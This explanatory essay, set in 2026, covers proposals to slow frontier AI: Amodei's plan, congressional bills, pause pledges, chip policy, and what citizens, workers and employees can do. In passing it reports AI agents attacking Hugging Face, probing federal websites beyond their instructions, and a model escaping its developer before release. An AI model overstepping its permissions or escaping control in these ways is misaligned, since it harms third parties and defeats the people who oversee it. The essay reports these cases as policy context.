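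Notebookcheck explains that the signatories want a slowdown that outsiders can verify, because a promise isn't enough when every company and country is under pressure to keep going. Inspectors can find a large data center fairly easily, since it uses as much electricity as a town. It would be harder to know what the computers were doing, because an AI designing its successor may look much like one writing ordinary software. That is a good reason to start developing tools for checking this before anyone needs them.

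### Amodei's plan

The plan that Amodei published on 30 November would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the fullest account of its five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, and regulators could block training, internal use or release.
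- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
- A company that had built a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work.
- A regulator could block models that passed certain levels of ability without a matching improvement in safety.

A company that finished such a model on 1 March couldn't use it to develop a successor until at least 30 April. The wait, which a regulator could extend, is meant to prevent a cycle in which each model builds a better one before people have had time to examine either.

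Amodei doesn't say what level of ability should trigger the last rule, or how much better a model must be before the wait applies, and companies would argue about both. Anthropic's voluntary steps are more modest than the law he wants. It is trying out a 14-day wait, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He could reply that a company can't be expected to wait as long when its rivals don't have to. Still, the training delay answers a complaint in TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* that in September no company backing the slowdown had named a model it would delay.

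The plan depends heavily on outside evaluators, because companies would otherwise be reporting on themselves. According to thezvi, Anthropic and OpenAI have given some evaluators access, but less than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies would prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes their warning that even perfectly aligned AI vastly beyond our understanding "may also be beyond our control". The proposal therefore addresses both misalignment and the fear that people could gradually lose influence to machines that do exactly as they are told.

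### The bills before Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Rep. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Her earlier version, which she wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have replaced state laws on frontier safety. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new one would override only weaker state laws and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI that helps to build AI. Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing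 an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law. With a published standard, companies would at least know what they had to prove.

The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and one Republican, goes furthest. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them, even internally. This matters because the models behind the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face included an unreleased prototype. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep people involved in AI research.

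But most of its measures wouldn't start until 18 months after it became law. If that happened in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin thinks AI might be able to do essentially all the work of building its successors by the summer of 2027. If he is right, only the emergency power to halt a model would take effect in time, because it would start almost immediately.

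The president is another obstacle. Trump has called the claim that AI will take over the world a "hoax", as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports, and he prefers voluntary commitments. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. If everyone votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even united Democrats would need about 30 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

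California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based, might act sooner. Its governor has recommended that the state be able to shut down a model in an emergency and limit how much computing power a company gives to AI that does AI research. The incoming governor has promised to follow through.

### A pause if everyone else pauses

Protesters have asked each company to promise publicly to pause if its rivals do. The promise wouldn't put any company at a disadvantage, because it would take effect only when every company had made it. It is meant to solve the collective action problem that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes.

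In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed a pause with a definite trigger. Whenever a model failed a test for dangerous abilities, its developer would stop certain research and notify other developers, who would stop related work too. They would resume only after studying the problem and putting safeguards in place. Companies could do this voluntarily, agree to let one auditor test all their models, or pause because the law required it.

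Much depends on who counts as "the others". If they include every Chinese company, the condition may never be met, and a company can make the promise without expecting to have to act on it. If they include only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the pause is easier to arrange, but their lead will shrink. It is still worth asking each company whether it would pause if the others did, because the answer would show whether it opposes a pause only because of its rivals. thezvi wants Amodei to answer, but Amodei has said only that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. "Infeasible" might mean that others won't join, but "undesirable" suggests that he wouldn't want an indefinite pause even if they did.

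### A ban on superintelligence

Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar want to permanently ban companies from developing or deploying superintelligence. The 2025 statement on superintelligence calls for a prohibition that could end once scientists and the public agreed.

WLRN quotes a summary of the Sanders and Casar bill that defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that is capable enough to dominate humans. This definition starts at human level, a much lower threshold than usual. A broad reading could cover models that the companies expect to build soon or, in some fields, already have, while a narrow reading might cover nothing until it is too late. Lawmakers would have to specify tests, and developers would have to stop before their models passed them.

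A ban by one country would also leave every other country free to continue. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that governments limit the computing power used to train any model and keep AI chips in facilities that inspectors can monitor. Counting chips is much easier than measuring intelligence. But developers keep finding ways to train more capable models on the same chips, so governments would have to tighten the limit over time.

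### Whether China would win

Sacks calls testing models before release "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. In a podcast quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he predicts that models will wait in line for approval and "China's gonna win".

How much of their lead American companies would lose in a delay depends partly on how Chinese companies make progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the Chinese companies would have less capable models to train on and less valuable secrets to steal. This is probably true of a company that follows closely behind, but it matters less for one that could take the lead by itself. A rule with no end date would be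 riskier than a single delay of two or three months, because the time lost would add up with each new model.

Amodei would protect America's lead by restricting China's access to chips. The current government's policy has been less consistent. Lau and colleagues report that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 American AI chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Congress is now considering a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips. A government that approves sales on that scale can't easily argue that a 60-day wait would lose the race.

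But chip restrictions make cooperation harder. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) reports that Chinese officials suspect American calls for a slowdown are a coordinated attempt to stop China catching up. A plan that also denies China chips is unlikely to reassure them. Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement. Sen. Maria Cantwell has suggested a more modest step, a secure line to Beijing for AI emergencies, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. This would not require either country to slow down.

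### Whether the rules would protect big companies

Sacks's other main objection is that Amodei's plan could lead to regulatory capture, because it would impose fixed costs such as audits. A $5 million audit would take 1% of the revenue of a company that earned $500 million a year, but would ruin one that earned $2 million. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) adds that the Civil Aeronautics Board approved no new major airlines in 40 years. Sacks and Townhall also doubt the independence of METR, which Amodei suggested as an evaluator, because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors.

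A fairly simple remedy for the cost problem is to reserve the heaviest duties for large companies. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan did this by limiting them to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue that had trained a frontier model. The airline example is also less worrying than it looks. Congress abolished the board's control over who could fly where and at what price, but a separate agency still certifies aircraft, and few people would want to fly without it. Rules for AI should likewise test whether a model is safe and leave the market to decide whether another company is needed.

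Anthropic itself has proposed that evaluators have no financial ties to the company they examine, and that a rating and assignment system stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator. The SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators, who would not depend on AI companies for money, but the government would have to hire experts whom those companies can pay far more.

Sacks also says that if Anthropic and OpenAI want to slow down, they should just do it. He thinks customers and the threat of lawsuits already give them reason to be careful. The delay at Anthropic shows he is partly right. But according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, the company has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and can't cancel about 80% of it. That makes a long voluntary pause very expensive. The article also points out that liability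 works only if a company can pay for the harm afterwards, and no company could pay for a catastrophe.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic has lobbied out of self-interest, though for weak rules. In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder than it is now. If so, Congress has good reason not to let AI companies write the law, but the risk of capture is a poor argument for having no law.

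### What to delay

Slowing AI might also delay cures, so it matters what governments choose to slow down. Observer would let research continue but test models more thoroughly before release, as regulators do with drugs. This would help against misuse, since criminals mostly use released models. But it would do little about loss of control, because a model can escape from its developer before release, as happened in July. More testing would also delay the benefits of models that already exist.

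Slowing the training of new frontier models while keeping existing ones available would do more to address loss of control and would sacrifice fewer benefits in the short run. Doctors and scientists would keep the tools they have, and specialised medical AI could continue to improve. The later loss would be the discoveries that the next models would have made possible.

### Resilience instead of restriction

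Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society better able to withstand harm and recover from it than restrict who can build powerful AI. They argue that uniting against a hypothetical superintelligence would require a few authorities to control the technology, which would worsen the concentration of power they already fear. Restrictions could also leave everyone dependent on a handful of models, so a flaw in one could cause failures everywhere at once. They think AI arms races are likely only in particular sectors, and that those sectors should have their own rules.

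This is a strong case for many of the defences against fraud and hacking, which would help even if criminals used a foreign model or no AI at all. It is weakest for harms from which society couldn't recover. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such harms speculative, so their policy is most convincing to people who already share their forecast.

The two approaches can also support each other. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack encryption standards meant to protect private data for decades. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough to form an emergency group to review it. They can strengthen the standards while the models that found the weakness remain inside the company. If Anthropic had published the models' weights first, defenders and attackers would have started at the same time.

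### If the long-run risk is small

Even someone who thinks the chance of losing control of AI is negligible has good reason to support incident reporting and whistleblower protection, because these measures would also reveal fraud and harm to children. The same person has good reason to support better defences at banks and software companies, liability for faulty products, a procedure for chatbots to follow when a user may be suicidal, and help for young people looking for a first job. The July agents broke into real businesses without being superintelligent, so companies should also isolate their hacking tests properly, and outside testing of frontier models for hacking and biological weapons is justified, provided that small developers are exempt.

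If the risk is small, a mandatory wait between models is harder to justify, and a permanent ban on superintelligence is harder still, because both sacrifice a lot to prevent something that probably wouldn't happen. The tools requested in the July letter would mean sacrificing less, and even someone who opposes a slowdown now could reasonably want governments to learn how to verify one.

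## What individuals can do, and what is known to work

Most measures against the larger risks from AI need a legislature or a company to act, so one person can usually affect them only indirectly. How much a person can do also depends on their position. An engineer at OpenAI can object to a model before its release, while most other people first hear of it when it is finished.

| Position | Main concerns | How acting is meant to help | Evidence that it works |
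|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen | Local costs, loss of control, who decides | Votes, marches and lawsuits put pressure on officials and companies | Strong for local building rules, weak for frontier training |
| Worker | Lost jobs | Bargaining with employers, or moving to work that AI assists | A few union contracts, and little on individual choices |
| Parent or user | Fraud, harm to children, a company's conduct | Changing habits, suing, or leaving a product | Small effects on loneliness, and one narrow concession after a boycott |
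| Donor | Any of them | Money pays for campaigns, research or outside testing | Very little on results |
| AI company employee | Loss of control | Objecting inside the company, warning the public or resigning | The most direct, though much of it comes from the companies |

### Votes on data centers

Citizens had their clearest success in local votes. On 3 November, communities in ten states voted on 41 data center measures and went against the industry on 40, according to a CNBC count reported in UA.News' *US voters back data center restrictions in 40 votes*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people that rejected a rule requiring extra review of industrial projects. Citizens had proposed more than half of the measures. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) quotes a campaign group's estimate that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigners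 by about 100 to 1.

Some of the new rules are severe. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes a Kansas measure that places a ten-year ban on data centers using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Many others are milder. According to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a typical measure caps a site's electrical demand at 25 megawatts, and some only pause construction for 180 days. State law often protects projects that already have approval.

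These votes address electricity bills, water and noise, and may well help people who live nearby, but they have probably done little to slow the training of frontier models. More than half the measures were in Ohio, where OpenAI said in August that it had secured 8 gigawatts of computing capacity on a single campus, 320 times the typical cap. Analysts quoted in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* think developers might move projects to other states. Local limits can even benefit companies that have already built data centers, because they face less competition and can charge higher rents. If hundreds of places adopted such limits, computing might become scarce enough to slow training, but these votes cover only 40 communities.

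Votes for candidates may matter more. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. This is consistent with the AP poll in which most voters put the economy or democracy first, because a voter can have several major reasons. Democrats who had campaigned partly on pausing data center construction won the governorships of Texas and Georgia. Many other issues also affected those elections, and a governor who pauses construction cannot control what companies train in other states.

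### Marches and the 3.5% figure

Marches against AI grew during 2026 but remained small.

| Date | City | Main organiser | Estimated size |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | London | PauseAI and Pull the Plug | 300 at the peak, 500 over the day |
| March | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Nearly 200 |
| 11 July | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | From just over 200 to about 400 |
| 21 November | London | PauseAI UK | From "hundreds" to about 1,000 |
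| 5 December | London | Pull the Plug, with more than 30 other groups | Hundreds |

The higher figure for July comes from Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026) and the lower from Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*. For November, Yeni Şafak reported hundreds and ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026) roughly 1,000. Even the low counts are an advance on the summer of 2025, when a PauseAI protest in London drew a few dozen people, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*

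The marchers want different things. Those interviewed in November mostly talked about extinction and wanted a pause. LaPresse's *Londra, protesta contro l'IA* (2026) reports that the December organisers complained of environmental damage, copyright violations, lost jobs and disinformation. Combining these causes brings out more people, but it also lets a government satisfy some of the marchers, for example with a copyright law, without restricting frontier training.

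Campaigners for many causes cite a finding by Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard, that no government had withstood a movement once 3.5% of the population took part in a single peak event. In Britain that would be about 2.4 million people, roughly 2,400 times the highest estimate for the November march.

The figure is a poor guide to AI campaigns, however. According to Commons Library, Chenoweth and Maria Stephan collected 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 with aims such as overthrowing a government or winning independence. Mass protest can bring down a ruler because workers stop the economy and soldiers refuse to fire on their neighbours. An AI company doesn't depend on protesters in that way. But a government can regulate AI without giving up power, so a campaign for regulation might succeed with far fewer people. Chenoweth warns that the figure may not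 apply to reform movements at all.

The 3.5% rule has exceptions even among revolutions. Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, notes that Bahrain's uprising failed although more than 6% of the population took part at its peak. Most successful mass nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%. Success has also become rarer. Harvard's Ash Center reports that mass movements for democracy have failed about 90% of the time since 2010.

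*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam et al., 2013) offers better evidence about ordinary politics. It uses rainfall to estimate the effect of the rallies that the conservative Tea Party movement held across the United States on 15 April 2009. Rain kept people at home in some districts for reasons unrelated to their opinions. Where it stayed dry, the rallies were larger, Republicans won more votes the following year, and members of Congress later voted more conservatively. So protest can change policy by changing elections. But those rallies drew hundreds of thousands of people, and a major party was ready to take up their demands.

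The San Francisco marchers asked every large AI company to promise to pause if all the others did. In September, Altman told OpenAI's staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, which is close to what the marchers wanted. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) links his shift to insiders' warnings, resignations and security failures. The marches may have helped make the idea familiar, but there is no good evidence that they changed his mind.

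### Going to court

On 12 November, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop them from developing or deploying new models. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the nonprofits are suing under a California law against unfair competition, and argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property such as computers. The complaint quotes the companies' leaders on the danger of AI destroying civilisation.

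State governments have brought similar cases. In September, Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, partly to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

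No court had ordered a halt when the nonprofits filed their suit, and a judge may hesitate to stop a whole industry over a harm that is mostly in the future. Such suits could still be useful if they reach the stage where plaintiffs can demand internal documents, since companies hold much of the evidence that outsiders lack. Few individuals can bring such a case. Families who have already suffered a loss are in a stronger position because they can point to a specific product and injury. *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025) describes seven new suits by users and relatives who blame ChatGPT for psychological harm.

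### Leaving ChatGPT

The largest boycott of the year began when OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon at the end of February, within hours of the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic breaking down. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to leave OpenAI. It hoped to exploit the company's heavy losses and shrinking market share, according to Common Dreams' *Don't Support Bootlickers*.

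QuitGPT soon claimed 2.5 million participants, but KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reports that the count included people who had only pledged to stop using ChatGPT or had shared a post about the boycott. Even if all of them had left, they would have been fewer than 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. The boycott seems to have contributed to one concession. Altman admitted on 2 March that the deal looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would add protections against surveillance, according to SlashGear's *Cries To 'Cancel ChatGPT' Grow Over Recent Department Of Defense Deal*.

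Many of those who left went to Claude. Its share of the visits that chatbots send to other websites rose from 0.92% in January to a weekly peak of 3.6%, then fell to 2.66% in April, according to TechRadar's *New figures claim ChatGPT usage at 'all-time low'* (2026). ChatGPT's share of the AI assistant market fell to 46.4% by late May. But *ChatGPT loses majority market share for first time as rivals grow* (Shah, 2026) also mentions the arrival of advertisements and a change of strategy at OpenAI, and ChatGPT's monthly users still grew by 62% in a year. In June it became the fastest app to reach a billion monthly users, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026).

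Boycotting one AI company is a reasonable response to its conduct, because the company can win customers back by changing what it does. Such a boycott does much less about the race to build more capable AI, since switching from ChatGPT to Claude, for example, only moves money from one frontier developer to another.

### Parents, workers and donors

Parents can do more about near-term harms at home than through any campaign. A fraudster who clones a child's voice usually needs the parent to stay on the line, so hanging up and calling the child on a familiar number defeats the scam, however good the copy is. In experiments on loneliness, human company helped more than chatbots, but the participants were students and adults, not young children. These results give parents more reason to help a child see friends than to expect much from a chatbot ban.

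Workers have had some success by bargaining together. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI. They had a strong union and skills that were hard to replace at short notice, and a graduate looking for a first job has neither. There is little evidence about what helps someone acting alone. In payroll records, young people's employment has held up better in occupations where people use AI as an aid, but nobody has shown that moving into such an occupation protects a career.

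Donors can fund work on almost any of these concerns, but it is hard to know what their money achieves. If local campaigns really did win 40 votes while being outspent 100 to 1, lack of money wasn't their main problem, though a few thousand dollars for leaflets may still matter in a small town. For loss of control, outside testing is one of the easier things to justify funding. METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's July incident without payment, so somebody else had to cover the cost, and evaluators who take no money from AI companies are easier to trust. Donors can also read what such groups publish, which gives them at least some idea of what their money supports.

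### Employees and career choices

Employees of AI companies have the most direct influence on frontier models. On 28 September OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised security concerns, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour.

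OpenAI had also paused training its latest models a few days earlier, for the second time in three months. Arab News' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* reports that the pause came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. Both training pauses followed OpenAI's own incidents. Staff and outside critics may have made it harder for the company to carry on as usual, but the timing is little evidence that marches, boycotts or local votes stopped a training run.

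Resigning is a stronger signal than objecting because the person gives something up, and Coxon's departure in September got far more attention than any march. But someone who leaves can't object at the next meeting, and if the most worried people all leave, those who remain will be less inclined to stop. Resigning therefore makes most sense for someone whose objections have already failed, or who knows something the public should hear.

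Safety research can produce measurable results, as Anthropic's experiments with ethical advice did, but it may also help a company sell its products and train its next model sooner. Someone choosing a career in the field should also count only the difference between their work and that of whoever would otherwise have had the job. That difference is probably larger in a government testing office that struggles to hire than in a laboratory with thousands of applicants.

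### Whether fear makes people act

Campaigners often try to frighten people into acting. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 papers covering 27,372 people, comparing those who saw a frightening message with those who saw a milder one or none. The frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, enough to take a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 61st.

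Messages that appealed to fear worked better when they also told people what they could do about the danger, but they did not backfire without that advice. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, said in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) that the team had found "no identifiable circumstances" in which such messages backfired.

*Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* describes an older theory, which predicts that people who feel threatened and helpless may try to control their fear instead of the danger, by avoiding the subject or denying the problem. University of Waterloo's *5c. Fear Appeals in Health Communication Campaigns* contrasts Tannenbaum and colleagues' result with a 2013 analysis of six studies, in which the effect of a threat depended on whether people felt able to act. Tannenbaum and colleagues'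 analysis has far more data, but the 2013 analysis used stricter tests, and both support giving people something to do.

Much of this research concerns health, where the recommended act is often simple and effective, such as getting vaccinated. Even there, a change of attitude may not lead to action. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured behaviour, and in it fear made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine. Individuals have no comparably simple and effective way to prevent a loss of control of AI, so a frightening talk about extinction is probably less likely to produce useful action than a frightening leaflet about smoking.

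### Fatalism and distress

Someone who is certain that AI will kill everyone has no more reason to act than someone who is certain it won't. The insiders' warnings don't support certainty that it will. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance within a decade is terrifying, but a risk of that size is well worth trying to reduce. Fatalism spreads easily when experts warn of a danger and admit they have no plan.

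Worry can do harm even when it is warranted. The closest large study is about climate change. *Climate anxiety in children and young people* (Hickman et al., 2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. More than 45% said their feelings about the climate interfered with their daily lives, and more than half agreed that humanity was doomed. The survey can't separate the effect of climate news from that of other troubles, and AI may affect people differently. Still, worry that no longer leads to action doesn't make AI safer, so a person in that position has good reason to read less about AI and to seek help if the worry persists.

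### Whether alarm feeds the race

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (March 2026), Marcus argues that people who warned of imminent human-level AI accelerated the race they wanted to slow. By insisting that language models would soon change the world, he argues, they gave the companies free publicity and persuaded the White House that the technology was vital to the nation. He thinks this helps explain why the Pentagon was so aggressive when Anthropic refused its terms. He also fears that people will ignore the warnings when the real danger arrives.

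The history of the companies supports him better than the Pentagon dispute does, because fear of AI helped create two of the three leading American developers. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they feared what Google might do with advanced AI, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it was too careless.

It is harder to show that alarm has made much difference since then. Investors could see ChatGPT's sales, and generals would have wanted software that finds targets without any warning about extinction. Marcus also based his case partly on the claim that such forecasts were hype, and models have since improved much faster than he expected. Alarm can evidently either slow the race or speed it up. In September it helped to persuade several chief executives to support a slowdown, while Trump refused to consider "putting on brakes" because the United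 States was ahead of China. A warning that emphasizes how much power AI will give its owner is more likely to feed the race than one that explains why nobody could control it.

### Violence and threats

On 10 April a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco. Guards put out the fire and nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan who had written online about AI causing human extinction, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that officers found a manifesto advocating the killing of AI executives and investors. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson, and new details about his mental health emerged at a July hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov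 cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

Two days after the fire, a car stopped outside the same house and a passenger appeared to fire a shot from the window. Police booked two people for negligent discharge of a gun. Thubron's *Sam Altman's San Francisco home targeted by Molotov cocktail and gunfire* gives no motive, so the shooting may have had nothing to do with AI. The motive was clearer in Indianapolis that month, where someone left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS" and fired about 13 shots at the home of a councilman who had supported a data center (Broadband Breakfast, *Opposition Toward OpenAI Brings Two Violent Attacks on CEO’s Home*, 2026). San Francisco police have also responded to several threats against employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

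Campaign groups condemned the firebombing. PauseAI said the suspect had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, but had no other involvement. In December 2025 he wrote there that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban. Another group, Stop AI, said it did not condone any violence, according to The Zambian Observer's *A flaming Molotov cocktail hits OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home*.

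PauseAI argues that people with legitimate fears are more likely to act alone and dangerously if they have no peaceful way to be heard. That is plausible, but one case can't establish it, and the suspect in this case had found a peaceful group. Attacks are wrong, and they are also likely to damage the cause. Chenoweth has found that organised armed violence makes otherwise nonviolent movements less likely to succeed, and killing an executive would leave the company, its computers and its rivals in place.

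### One person with two worries

Suppose a 23-year-old with a computing degree can't find a programming job. She has also read that the head of alignment research at Anthropic puts the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%. She has a lot of control over how she responds to the job problem, but almost no control over whether AI kills everyone.

Her job search needs attention this month. She could look for jobs where people use AI as an aid, also apply in occupations less exposed to AI, and learn to supervise the agents that now write much of the code. Supervising agents means using the products of the companies she fears, but giving those products up would hurt her prospects and have no noticeable effect on the risk of extinction.

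Applying for jobs won't make AI safer, so she has to address the second worry through other people. She could spend an hour writing to her representative in Congress about one specific measure, such as testing models before companies use them internally. The letter would matter more if her representative is a Republican, because Democrats can't override a veto alone. She could also join a march or a local group, which might do more than spending another evening reading forecasts alone. If her town votes on a 25-megawatt cap, she may support it for the sake of her electricity bill, but it won't help her find a job and is unlikely to delay a frontier model.

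The two worries would conflict if OpenAI offered her a job training new models. Accepting would solve the first and, by her own reckoning, add slightly to the second. A job testing models for a government or an independent evaluator would suit her better, but those jobs are scarce and she may not get one. She could reasonably take an ordinary programming job instead and keep writing to Congress. If three months pass without an interview, she should change how she looks for work, regardless of what has happened in Washington.
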